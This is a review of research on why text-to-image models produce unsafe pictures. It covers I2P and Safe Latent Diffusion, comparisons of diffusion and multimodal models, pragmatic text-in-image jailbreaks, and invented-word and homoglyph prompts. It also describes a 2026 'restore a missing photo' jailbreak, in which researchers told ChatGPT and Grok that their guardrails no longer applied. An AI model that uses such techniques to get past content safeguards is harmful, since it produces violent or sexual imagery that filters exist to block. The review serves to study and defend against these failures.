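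Stable Diffusion 2.0 offers a partial check, because its developers filtered sexual pictures out of the data before training the backbone. Average nudity in the country test fell from 36% for version 1.4 (rounded slightly differently earlier) to 12%. On I2P, the unsafe rate for sexual prompts fell from 35% to 29%, while the rates for hate, harassment and illegal activity rose slightly. We would expect roughly this pattern if the sexual pictures had caused the nudity, since the filter targeted only those pictures. But version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, and separating the two effects would require an experiment that changes only the training data.

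### Steering away from a list of harms

Safe Latent Diffusion, the remedy that gives the paper its title, is an extension of classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes a third prediction of the noise, using a list of harms (violence, nudity, cruelty and so on) as its prompt. The program then subtracts a safety term:

new guided prediction = ordinary guided prediction − scale × safety term

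safety term = weight × (prediction for harms − prediction without prompt)

The program sets the weight separately for each of the 16,384 numbers in the picture's compressed form. If the prediction with the prompt is above the prediction for harms by more than a small threshold, the weight is zero. Otherwise the program multiplies the gap between the two by a large factor and caps the result at one. (The printed formula has one as a minimum, but the paper's discussion describes a maximum.)

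In the earlier example, the network predicted 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, and guidance at a scale of 7.5 gave 0.95. If the list of harms gives a prediction of 0.32, the user's prompt is pushing this number much as the harms do. The weight is then one, the safety term is 0.12, and the guided prediction falls to 0.95 − 7.5 × 0.12 = 0.05. If the harms instead gave 0.22, the prompt's prediction would be higher by 0.08, which exceeds the threshold of 0.025 in the paper's "strong" setting. The safety term would then be zero, and the guided prediction would stay at 0.95.

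The strong setting also does not correct the first seven steps, so that the overall composition can form first. A momentum term then speeds up corrections that continue in the same direction. The maximum setting corrects from the first step and raises the threshold to 1, so the correction applies almost everywhere.

The table gives the unsafe rates on I2P.

| Type of prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With strong setting | With maximum setting | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
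|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 15% | 9% | 44% |
| Harassment | 34% | 13% | 9% | 40% |
| Violence | 43% | 17% | 14% | 44% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| Sexual | 35% | 9% | 6% | 29% |
| Shocking | 52% | 20% | 13% | 51% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 9% | 6% | 37% |
| All prompts | 39% | 13% | 9% | 40% |

At the maximum setting, the remaining 9% is about what the classifiers would flag by mistake. A simpler method, which replaces the prediction made without a prompt with one made from the list of harms as a negative prompt, only reduced the rate to 18%. In the country test, the strong setting cut nudity to 12.0% for Japan and 9.25% on average. Countries with the highest nudity rates before the change still tended to have higher rates afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

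The corrected pictures scored worse on FID (18.28 with the strong setting, 14.43 without it), but people judged them equal or better in quality in 63% of comparisons and equal or better at matching the prompt in about 60%. Those comparisons used DrawBench, a general set of prompts, so we can't tell from them whether the corrected I2P pictures still showed what their users had in mind. The correction would have overridden the request of a user who wanted gore.

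The method works only because the model has already learned what the listed harms look like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all pictures of those harms from the training data, but they do want developers to correct severe imbalances like the one for Japan.

### Later results on I2P

*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, a 2023 follow-up from the same group, found that various text-to-image models, not just Stable Diffusion, produced inappropriate output on a large scale. Researchers still use I2P to test new safeguards and attacks.

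More recently, *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared I2P with newer sets of prompts and found that 32.0% of the pictures generated from I2P were risky. This is close to the corrected figure of 33%, although the detectors were different. The I2P prompts had an average perplexity of 2,587. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and fluent sentences score low. For their own set, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite prompts to make the intended harm clear, which lowered the perplexity to 86. These prompts produced risky pictures 74.1% of the time.

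Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the older prompts produce risky pictures mainly because the wording is ambiguous and the models are random. If so, many of the harmful pictures from I2P are the model's random interpretations of unclear prompts. The numbers support this only weakly. Many people write Stable Diffusion prompts as lists of artists' names and styles, which are hard for a language model to predict even when their meaning is clear. They also discarded prompts that failed to give the intended harm on two image models, which would have raised the success rate of their own set even without the rewriting.

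They also tested Safe Latent Diffusion on these clearer prompts, again with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of violent prompts that produced a risky picture fell from 74.2% to 17.9%, but for pornographic prompts it fell only from 97.6% to 87.4%. Perhaps nudity that the model adds is easier to remove than nudity that the user spelled out, though this doesn't fit the result for violence very well, because those prompts were explicit too. The scoring was also strict. A prompt counted as risky if either of its two pictures was, so a safeguard that worked on half of all pictures would still leave a rate of about 75%.

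### A photograph that nobody supplied

The I2P prompts describe a picture, but a request that people began to share in 2026 left the picture almost entirely open. Users asked a chatbot to restore a photograph without attaching one. The results were eerie enough to spread as a joke.

Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (2026) describes one reporter's attempts to have the two chatbots restore missing or blank pictures. When the reporter uploaded nothing, ChatGPT repeatedly replied that there was no attachment, but it "restored" a blank white picture into weird and sometimes disgusting scenes. Google's Gemini returned the blank picture unchanged and generated pictures only when there was no attachment. Most of these were harmless, but the third was disturbing enough that the outlet chose not to publish it.

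Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, examined the viral request in early May. By changing a word or two, its researchers got ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, to produce scenes of extreme violence and sexual abuse. The BBC reported the finding in June 2026 but withheld the wording. It saw some of the pictures, including one of a dead young woman covered in blood and another of a frightened woman, bound and gagged. All the people in the pictures were AI-generated adults.

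Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, without much success. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said that it had investigated the trend and added more safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard found that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. Two existing safeguards must have failed to stop such pictures. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), OpenAI's documentation describes classifiers that screen requests and a reasoning model that checks each picture before the user sees it.

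In June, Mindgard found that the same request worked on Grok, and in July it published a comparison, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* (2026). ChatGPT's pictures resembled crime-scene photographs or illicit phone footage, while Grok's were closer to horror films and studio erotica. Mindgard had reported the problem to Grok's developer, known as xAI or SpaceXAI, and again received an automated reply. The company also did not respond to Axios. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios journalists tried the request. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed and supplied a video of the request working.

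None of these accounts gives the rate of harmful pictures. We don't know how many pictures Mindgard generated, how many were harmless, or how the researchers chose the ones they showed to journalists. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from a striking result. There is little doubt that the pictures exist, given what the BBC saw, but the refusals Axios received suggest that a single attempt may often fail.

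### Why there was a picture at all

A person asked to restore a missing photograph would ask for it. A model that draws one anyway has made some kind of mistake, and the same mistake occurs in harmless settings. In *Gemini’s Nano Banana 2 can hallucinate images it was never given*, Ludditus (2026) asked Gemini to redraw an attached cartoon of a fat cat and a mouse, but nothing was attached. Gemini produced a picture anyway.

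Whether this counts as misinterpreting the prompt is debatable. The model seems to understand "restore" or "redraw", but it misses that the request falsely assumes a photograph is attached. ChatGPT's first replies to Android Authority show that it could notice the missing attachment at least some of the time. The reporter suspected that the wording pushed the chatbots towards producing a picture instead of a reply. This mistake explains only why the model produced a picture, not why the picture was harmful. A model that overlooks a missing photograph could equally draw something harmless, such as a wedding, and Ludditus' request produced no violent imagery.

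### What filled the gap

Learned associations could supply harmful content that the prompt did not ask for. *MIRAGE* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, and found that they often describe a picture in detail when they have not received one. These descriptions appear to come from what a model has learned about the context, including its biases, and they look no different from descriptions of real pictures. Naming the test a question came from made the models' answers significantly more accurate, so a small cue in the text can determine what a model describes. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found that the effect leaves a recognisable trace in a model's internal activity and involves two separate mechanisms. Both studies concern models that write about pictures, but a model that generates pictures may well fill in a missing photograph in a similar way.

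The contrast between ChatGPT and Grok is evidence for this explanation. Both systems received the same request, so the difference between crime-scene realism and glossy horror must come from the systems themselves. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that the training material could be the cause. The two products may also rewrite requests differently or apply different style instructions, and outsiders can't inspect either one. Malwarebytes quotes Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, as saying that the dead woman in one picture "is based on someone", or on a compilation of murdered women. Nobody has matched the picture to a real photograph.

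Learned associations alone do not easily explain why the pictures became so much worse after Mindgard's edit. The edit changed only a word or two and did not change the model's training, so those words must have mattered. The published accounts disagree about what the words conveyed.

Garraghan told the BBC that the instruction looked "perfectly innocent" and did not specify a subject, and that ChatGPT chose the gore "of its own volition". Axios, which reviewed the prompt, agrees that it never explicitly requested sexual or violent content. Mindgard's own article adds that, although the researchers did not ask for this material, they told the model that its guardrails no longer applied. Malwarebytes describes a stronger hint, saying that the researchers persuaded ChatGPT that the original picture was extremely graphic.

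All of these statements could be true together, since a prompt can imply something without requesting it, but they lead to different conclusions. If Malwarebytes is right, an ordinary reader would also have expected a gruesome picture, and the model was following an implied request, which is a fairly simple kind of compliance. Mindgard's version leaves more for the model to supply, because a statement that no restrictions apply does not name a subject. That version is also hard to call neutral, though, because it would lead a reader to expect something that restrictions normally prevent, which in an image generator mostly means sex and violence.

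Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating AI who had no part in the research, told the BBC that models do not understand intent or context. If she is right, "volition" is the wrong word. But a model can count as complying with a prompt without understanding it as a person would, as long as its pictures change as a reader would expect from the implied meaning of the words.

Latent exploitation is also possible, because Mindgard's researchers kept altering the wording and noticed which changes gave worse pictures. Nightingale speaks of dark "corners of latent space", apparently meaning material stored in the model. But this request still worked after several rewordings and on products from two companies, which makes it more likely that its meaning caused the harmful pictures.

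A controlled test could settle most of this. Researchers would run the request many times with and without the hint and count the violent pictures in each group. They would also try a different hint, such as one saying that the missing photograph came from a children's party. If the pictures changed to match the hint, the model was following it. If violent pictures still appeared with every hint removed, learned associations would be the better explanation.

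### A misreading or a plausible guess

Nearly every prompt is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out details that the picture has to show. "A woman in a park" doesn't specify the woman's age, her clothes or the weather, so the model has to fill them in. Filling in a detail is not an error, but it becomes prompt misinterpretation when an ordinary reader would say that the prompt ruled the detail out or gave no reason to expect it. Even a detail that is very common in the training data can fail this test, because the data can be very different from what the reader has in mind.

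In the country test, "body" is ambiguous and a reader might imagine a nude figure, so some nudity is a plausible guess, even if an unwelcome one. But the prompt had the same form for every country, and the word "Japanese" gives no reason to expect nudity more than twice as often as average. The excess is misinterpretation, since the model treated a nationality as if it had a sexual meaning. Detecting this required a comparison with 49 other countries.

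The remedy depends on the cause. If the model misreads a word, the developer has to weaken the association behind the misreading. If it makes a plausible guess about something the prompt leaves open, the result can be just as harmful, but the developer can choose a safer default, such as drawing people clothed unless the user asks otherwise. If a photograph is missing, the model should request the file, because the user wants a particular picture and no default can supply its contents.

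Most I2P prompts have no near-identical prompts to compare them with. Researchers could instead show each prompt to people who have not seen the pictures and ask whether nudity or violence would surprise them. Without such judgements, the 39% is an unknown mix of requests that the model carried out, plausible guesses and misreadings.

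## Models that understand prompts better and produce more unsafe images

Leng and colleagues compared two diffusion models with five multimodal language models and found that the multimodal models, which understand prompts better, produced more unsafe images. This is the opposite of what we would expect if most harmful images came from misread prompts. They attribute part of the gap to comprehension, because the diffusion models often failed to draw what a prompt described, and the classifier labelled nearly all of those failed images safe.

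### The comparison

The diffusion models were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo version, which can make an image in as few as four steps. The multimodal language models were Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro (a scaled-up Janus), TokenFlow and VILA-U. Each model made ten images from each of 1,184 prompts, 82,880 in total, with all external safeguards switched off.

The prompts included 404 from Lexica, 220 from I2P and 500 toxic posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board. Another 30 "template" prompts used the same list-like description of a painting with unsafe phrases inserted. Leng and colleagues then rewrote these 30 as long, complex sentences with more detail.

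OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated classifier, labelled each picture safe or unsafe. On the long template prompts, the average unsafe rate was 28.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0% for Turbo. Rates for the multimodal models ranged from 30.0% for TokenFlow to 61.3% for Janus Pro. TokenFlow produced only six more unsafe pictures out of 300 than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On average, the diffusion models also had lower rates than the multimodal models on the other four sets of prompts.

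One possible explanation was that the multimodal models elaborate on a prompt internally and make it more toxic. To test this, Leng and colleagues asked three of them to rephrase the long template prompts and scored the results for toxicity. The average score fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247, which does not support this explanation. The test is indirect, though, because a model may process a prompt differently when generating an image than when rephrasing the prompt on request.

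### Damaged pictures that count as safe

The diffusion models often produced black patches, meaningless pixels or fragments of text from complicated prompts. Leng and colleagues call these images damaged. They suspected that the models had failed to understand the prompts, but the unsafe words might also have triggered an internal defence.

To tell these explanations apart, they took 50 of the 4chan posts, chosen for their varied and complex language, and replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. For example, a crude sentence about sex became a sentence about a hug. If unsafe words caused the damage, most of it should disappear with the harmless versions. The table gives the share of damaged pictures.

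| Model | Unsafe prompts | Harmless versions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Janus | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Bagel | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| TokenFlow | 0% | 4.5% |
| Janus Pro and VILA-U (each) | 0% | 0% |

The rates hardly changed, so the unsafe words were not the main cause of the damage, and the damage is not a sign that the diffusion models had learned to avoid harmful content. But the damage did make the models look safer, because the Moderation API labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. If 80 of every 100 pictures are damaged and nearly all of those count as safe, the unsafe rate can't be much higher than 20%, even if every undamaged picture is unsafe.

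Two annotators judged which pictures were damaged, and they agreed on 89.6% of them. The design called for 500 pictures per model and version, but a figure such as 75.5% is impossible with 500 pictures because it doesn't give a whole number. All the figures are possible with 200 pictures, so the annotators may have judged only a sample. Using a sample would matter little for a difference as large as 80.0% against 4.5%.

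Some of the damaged pictures may have been unsafe. Leng and colleagues say that some simply display the words of the prompt. If the prompt is a hateful post and the words are legible, the picture is hateful too, and a classifier that looks mainly for harmful scenes could miss it.

### The same prompts in Chinese

Leng and colleagues also translated the 30 long template prompts into Chinese. Both diffusion models then produced no unsafe pictures, because their output was damaged or unrelated to the prompts. The multimodal models still produced unsafe pictures, at rates of 18.3% for Janus and 24.3% for VILA-U.

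Comparing the same model across languages gives better evidence about comprehension than comparing different models, because the weights stay the same. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's 28.0% in English shows that it could draw many of these scenes, but the Chinese prompts did not produce them. A tester who used only Chinese prompts might conclude that the model was safe.

Janus and VILA-U also produced fewer unsafe images from Chinese prompts, at about half their English rates or less. Poorer comprehension of Chinese could explain this, at least for Janus. *UniGenBench++* (2025), which tests how well models follow prompts in both languages, gives Janus 60.37 out of 100 for long English prompts and 33.63 for long Chinese ones. The diffusion model Z-Image scores 89.17 on the long Chinese prompts, slightly higher than in English, so the failure in Chinese is not a general weakness of diffusion models.

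The Chinese result shows that misreading a prompt can prevent harm. A model that misreads a description of something harmful will probably draw something else, whereas a model that understands it can comply. The multimodal models therefore probably produced most of their extra unsafe images by complying with harmful prompts.

This doesn't rule out misreading as a cause of harm when the prompt is innocent, as when Stable Diffusion treated "Japanese" as a sexual term. Leng and colleagues chose all their prompts to elicit unsafe pictures, so there was little chance for better comprehension to prevent any. A fairer test would be to give both kinds of model innocent prompts and count the harmful pictures.

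A model that understands a prompt better must also fill in the details the prompt leaves out. Leng and colleagues wrote ten sexual prompts that did not mention gender and had people label the images. Women made up 80.0% of the people in Bagel's images, 62.7% in VILA-U's and 55.6% in Janus's, but only 18.0% in Janus Pro's. The prompts gave no reason to prefer either gender, so these differences must come from the models.

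### Other differences between the models

The models differ in their training data and design as well as their comprehension, as Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd did in the earlier comparison. It is also unclear whether all the multimodal models understand prompts better. The table gives scores from UniGenBench++ and from DPG-Bench, an older test that uses detailed prompts. The DPG-Bench scores come from *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026), which proposes a training method for Bagel.

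| Model | UniGenBench++, short English prompts | UniGenBench++, long English prompts | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 62.89 | 64.35 | 83.86 |
| Bagel | 59.91 | 71.26 | 84.03 |
| Janus | 51.60 | 60.37 | 79.68 |
| Janus Pro | 61.36 | 71.11 | 84.19 |

Bagel and Janus Pro do better on long prompts, which fits Leng and colleagues' explanation. But Janus Pro scores lower than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on all three measures, yet damaged only 4.5% of its pictures from the unsafe posts. General comprehension, at least as these tests measure it, can't explain the difference in damage rates.

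The 4chan posts may be a special case because they are often just remarks, whereas the tests use prompts that describe a picture. One post used crude slang to call a place filthy. The two diffusion models drew the words themselves, while Janus and VILA-U drew filthy, run-down places. Models trained on chat or other ordinary writing may be better at turning a remark into a scene.

Another possibility is that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large treats some remarks as words to display. It renders text moderately well, scoring 34.20 on the text-rendering part of UniGenBench++ with short English prompts, where Janus and Bagel score zero. This would explain the pictures full of text, but not the meaningless pixels. The model would still be misreading the prompt, but it would be mistaking what the user wants done with the words rather than what they mean.

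Diffusion itself is unlikely to be the cause, because Bagel also generates pictures by removing noise and produced very few damaged ones. Counting damaged pictures generated from ordinary captions would be a useful further control. If Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rarely produced damaged pictures from those captions, the style of the posts would be the likely cause. If most of the pictures were still damaged, the problem would lie in the model or in how the researchers ran it.

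Each template prompt has a short, list-like version and a long version written as a complex sentence, which allows another check. If the gap between diffusion and multimodal models exists because diffusion models handle complex sentences poorly, their unsafe rates should fall more than those of the multimodal models on the long versions. According to a second classifier, the rate fell from 41.0% to 38.3% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 43.0% to 33.7% for Turbo, but the largest drop was for VILA-U, a multimodal model, from 60.7% to 44.3%. The check is imperfect because the long versions also contain more harmful detail, but it gives little support to the idea that complex sentences explain the gap on these prompts.

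### The effect of the classifier and the safeguards

Leng and colleagues chose the Moderation API because it agreed with people on 89.2% of 400 pictures, compared with 73.5% for the second classifier, Unsafe Diffusion. They say that Unsafe Diffusion shows the same trend, which is true on average but not for every model. On the long template prompts, Janus had an unsafe rate of 31.3%, lower than both diffusion models, while Bagel and Janus Pro were above 60%.

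Another diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell, also complicates the comparison. Its unsafe rate on the short template prompts, as measured by the second classifier, was 49.0%, higher than Janus's 39.0% or TokenFlow's 39.7%.

The classifier even affects how much of the gap the damaged pictures could explain. If damage was as common across all 500 posts as in the sample of 50, and damaged pictures would otherwise have been unsafe as often as the rest, dividing a model's unsafe rate by its share of undamaged pictures gives a rough corrected rate. With the second classifier, Turbo's rate on the posts rises from 7.6% to about 22%, higher than every multimodal model except VILA-U, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large reaches only 6%, lower than all five multimodal models. With the Moderation API and an image filter switched on, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large instead rises from 2.7% to about 14%, higher than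 two of the multimodal models, and Turbo reaches only 4%. VILA-U's rate is about 37% or more in both cases, so the damaged pictures alone don't explain its lead.

That image filter was part of a separate test of external safeguards. With the filter on, 44.3% of Janus Pro's images from the long template prompts were both unsafe and unblocked, compared with 19.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The gap remained on most prompts with this one simple safeguard in place, but on the short template prompts Bagel's rate (26.7%) was slightly below that of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (27.7%).

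Commercial products have more elaborate safeguards. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested such products and open models, using their own prompts and a panel of three AI judges. For pictures made from text alone, the unsafe rate was 26.4% for GPT-5 and 44.0% for Gemini 2.5, compared with 64.1% for Janus Pro and 66.8% for Bagel. The image model in Gemini 2.5 follows prompts far better than Janus Pro, scoring 87.29 against 61.36 on the short English prompts of UniGenBench++, so a finished product can understand prompts better without producing more unsafe pictures. Lee and colleagues found that whenever the two commercial products refused to make a picture, the surrounding system had blocked the request. The model itself never declined in words, though it often did when asked for text.

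Lee and colleagues also note that a low risk score can mean either that a model is well aligned or that it failed to follow the instruction. They therefore had each model judge its own output. Most models agreed with the outside judges only about 60% of the time, so a model that draws a harmful scene correctly may not classify it as harmful.

They also report that models with better general scores tend to be less safe. For images, the evidence is a correlation of 0.53 across four models. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, nearly half the time.

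### A harmless picture with harmless words

A prompt can also request a picture and words that are harmful only in combination. In a mild, invented example, a photograph of a thinly frozen pond is harmless, and so is a sign that says "Safe for skating", but a picture of the sign beside the pond could get somebody hurt. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 1,400 such prompts, called Multimodal Pragmatic Unsafe Prompts. "Pragmatic" refers to pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning.

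They had GPT-4 write prompts that each describe a scene and the words to appear in it. They removed any prompt in which the scene or the words were unsafe on their own, and kept the 10% whose combination of scene and words they considered most clearly harmful. The final set has 500 prompts for hate speech, 400 for physical harm, 300 for fraud and 200 for pornography.

Nine models made one picture from each prompt, and GPT-4o judged whether the combination was unsafe. The table also shows how often text-recognition software found part of the requested wording in the picture.

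| Model | Unsafe pictures | Wording partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDalle | 69.1% | 48.4% |
| DALL-E 3 | 68.2% | 50.4% |
| Proteus | 62.9% | 31.4% |
| DeepFloyd | 59.1% | 37.0% |
| SDXL | 44.4% | 18.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 38.2% | 16.4% |
| GlyphControl | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| DALL-E 2 | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4% | 3.3% |

The figures for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 cover only the pictures that OpenAI's filters let through. DALL-E 3's filters let through pictures for 76.9% of prompts, so about 52% of all its prompts led to an unsafe picture. All the rates are approximate because GPT-4o agreed with people on only 74.3% of 482 pictures.

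The two columns rank the models in almost the same order. Pictures with fully correct wording were also unsafe more often than pictures with incorrect wording. Liu, Lai and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on a model's ability to write, and they attribute Safe Latent Diffusion's low rate of unsafe pictures mainly to its poor spelling. Its steering away from listed harms may also have helped, but part of its apparent safety comes from failing at the task, as with the damaged pictures. Larger versions of DeepFloyd also produced more unsafe pictures than smaller ones.

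The generator draws the requested scene and tries to write the requested words, so it doesn't misread these prompts in any obvious way. The more accurately it does both, the more harmful the image tends to be. This is close to compliance, but the results don't show that the generator represents what the words and the scene mean together. It could put the sign beside the pond without connecting the word "safe" with the thin ice. Liu, Lai and colleagues likewise suggest that the models write the words correctly without deeply understanding how they relate to the picture.

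The safeguards fail to detect the combination. To test filters that check prompts, Liu, Lai and colleagues added four safe variants of each unsafe prompt, so that 80% of the 7,000 prompts were safe. A filter that let everything through would be right 80% of the time. None of the filters in the main test beat that by more than 0.3 percentage points in any category, and most did worse. The prompt filter Latent Guard reached 80.0% even after training on prompts of this kind. Image classifiers did little better, which is unsurprising because they mostly look for nudity, gore and similar content.

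Removing harmful examples from the training data would probably not solve the problem either. In a sample of 1,000 captioned pictures from LAION-400M, a public collection of training data, 25.2% contained writing that matched the caption, and 1.6% were harmful only because of the combination of words and picture. Liu, Lai and colleagues acknowledge that models would still produce such pictures even if the training data contained none. A model that has learned to draw ponds and to write on signs can combine the two in a harmful way without having seen an example.

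## Invented words, look-alike letters and added strings that change the picture

A string that means nothing to a reader can consistently change what a model draws. Such strings are the hardest cases to classify. Most of the research uses harmless targets such as birds, cities and swans. These make the mechanism easier to study, but the results don't measure how often such strings lead to harmful pictures.

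### The hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

The text in images from OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in 2022, was often gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) used some of this gibberish as prompts. They took two strings from a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. When used as prompts, "Vicootes" produced images of vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds. They concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have a hidden vocabulary.

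Their own results were uneven. A longer phrase produced insects about half the time and mostly other animals otherwise. When they combined it with the bird phrase to ask for birds eating bugs, only some of the pictures showed that. The bird phrase was much more reliable, but it produced flying insects in some artistic styles. Many other gibberish words gave random pictures, and finding a consistent one took a lot of experimentation.

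The claim has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that certain nonsense strings consistently produce a certain kind of picture, and the second is that the gibberish DALL-E 2 writes in its pictures means something. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, found that the bird phrase gave birds every time and accepted the first part for that phrase, but he doubted the second. Sankaran (2022) reports in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests* that Hilton got sea-related pictures when he added "3d render" to the insect phrase. He also repeated a prompt about two whales discussing food, which had given Daras and Dimakis a string that produced seafood. According to IFLScience's *Text-to-image AI has created its own secret language, researcher claims*, the whales' dialogue in his picture was "Evve waeles",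 which he took to be either nonsense or a garbled "whales".

Hilton thought the seafood was luck. Daras replied with another example. A word from a picture of two men talking about soccer produced sports in about four out of ten images. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often random strings produce sports. Anyone who tries enough strings will also find a few that seem to work.

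DALL-E 2 can't reply that it doesn't understand a prompt, so it always draws something, as The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* points out. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) tested Midjourney 6.1 with 130 prompts it was unlikely to know, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, and Finnish and Tagalog words. Unrelated prompts kept producing the same ten "default images", such as a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

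So a string that repeatedly produces the same picture may mean nothing to the model. To show that it does mean something, we also need other unfamiliar strings to produce different pictures. Midjourney's default images often contain birds, which is a reason for some caution about the bird phrase. But DALL-E 2 is a different model, and it produced other subjects from other gibberish.

### Words built from familiar pieces

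The way CLIP splits text into tokens explains the birds better. Its tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. The tokenizer can split any word, even an invented one, into pieces already in its vocabulary. During training, all the captions that contain a piece shape that piece's vector.

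Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggests that the effect could be at least partly due to "Apoploe vesrreaitais" sharing tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of the swift and weaver families. Hilton, quoted in Futurism's *Speak to Me*, guessed that the effect was random chance or, if pressed, that it arose because the phrase looks like the scientific name of a bird or bug. Daras and Dimakis themselves conjectured that CLIP gives the phrase a vector close to that of "bird", which is compatible with the token explanation, but they could not look inside DALL-E 2 to check.

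Removing single characters from the gibberish changed the pictures in very specific ways, and The Conversation cites this as a reason to doubt that tokens explain everything. This objection may be weaker than it seems, because removing a character can also change how the tokenizer splits the word.

Millière also invented his own words. Some combined parts of the words for one thing in several languages. One such mixture, of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for birds, produced images of birds in DALL-E 2. Other invented words contained no meaningful parts and only resembled a type of word. "Woldenbüchel", which is not a real place, produced scenes of a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" produced an old Italian town. Invented Latin species names produced images of living things.

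The mixed-language words worked even when Millière cut the original words in places that did not match CLIP's tokens, so a lookup of familiar tokens can't fully explain the effect. The encoder probably also combines small fragments into something it can recognise, which would help it handle misspellings and rare names.

Many of the invented words also worked on DALL-E mini, an unrelated model with different training data, a different tokenizer and no diffusion. Others produced the wrong subject. A mixed-language word for butterflies produced mushrooms on DALL-E mini, but a different mixture without the French piece produced butterflies on both models. Words meant to produce birds and lizards produced houses. Millière suggests that DALL-E mini may have responded to their French look and drawn French-looking buildings. All of this evidence is sample pictures, with no count of how often each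 word worked.

Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built 200 nonsense words from English letter groups that tend to carry a meaning, such as "sn-" (snout, sniff) and "-oid" (android, humanoid). He compared them with 100 random pronounceable words and 50 unpronounceable strings, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make 16 pictures from each. He then measured how often a picture's closest match among all 5,664 pictures (including those from four real or well-known words) came from the same word. The average was 37% for the constructed words, 21% for the random words and 14% for the unpronounceable strings, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

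Seven of the constructed words scored 100%. Fraser excluded four of them because they contained or resembled real words, such as "skogum", which contains the Swedish word for "forest" and produced forests. He describes the other three as new concepts that the model built from sound patterns: "snudgeoid" (robots), "crashax" (off-road vehicles) and "broomix" (a character in the style of the Asterix comics). But he excluded "crashor" for containing "crash", which "crashax" also contains, and "broomix" contains "broom". CLIP also processes only text, not sound. A simpler reading is that familiar letter groups help a word score highly, whether or not their sound suggests anything to a person.

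Two of the random words also scored 100%, but both turned out to be real. "Gopis" are milkmaids in Hindu tradition, and "coxen" appears in the name of an Australian parrot. A string may look like nonsense only because the reader doesn't know the word.

### Letters that look the same

The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A look identical on a screen, but software treats them as different characters because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives each its own number. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues replaced single letters in prompts with such look-alikes, often in minor words like "a" and "of".

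When the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" was a Greek A, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. Replacing one letter of "A photo of an actress" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic look-alike changed the faces, clothes and jewellery to match cultural stereotypes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 behaved similarly, although the effect was sometimes less clear. Longer prompts could also weaken the effect.

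Training data can explain this. Captions with Greek letters probably accompany many pictures of Greece, and a large model can learn the association from relatively few examples. The association depends on which captions a model has seen. The letter "ọ" occurs in Vietnamese and in several African languages, and it produced Vietnamese features in DALL-E 2 but African ones in Stable Diffusion.

Struppek and colleagues present good evidence that the effect comes from the text encoder. CLIP's vectors for single characters cluster by script. The researchers subtracted the vector for a Latin character from the vector for a Korean or Arabic one and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures shifted towards the corresponding culture even though the prompt contained no unusual letters.

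They also tested whether words linked to a culture have vectors closer to that culture's characters than to Latin ones. For CLIP, the effect was significant for all five scripts, ranging from 1.07 to 1.86 standard deviations. A version of CLIP trained on a hundred languages showed no significant effect for any of them.

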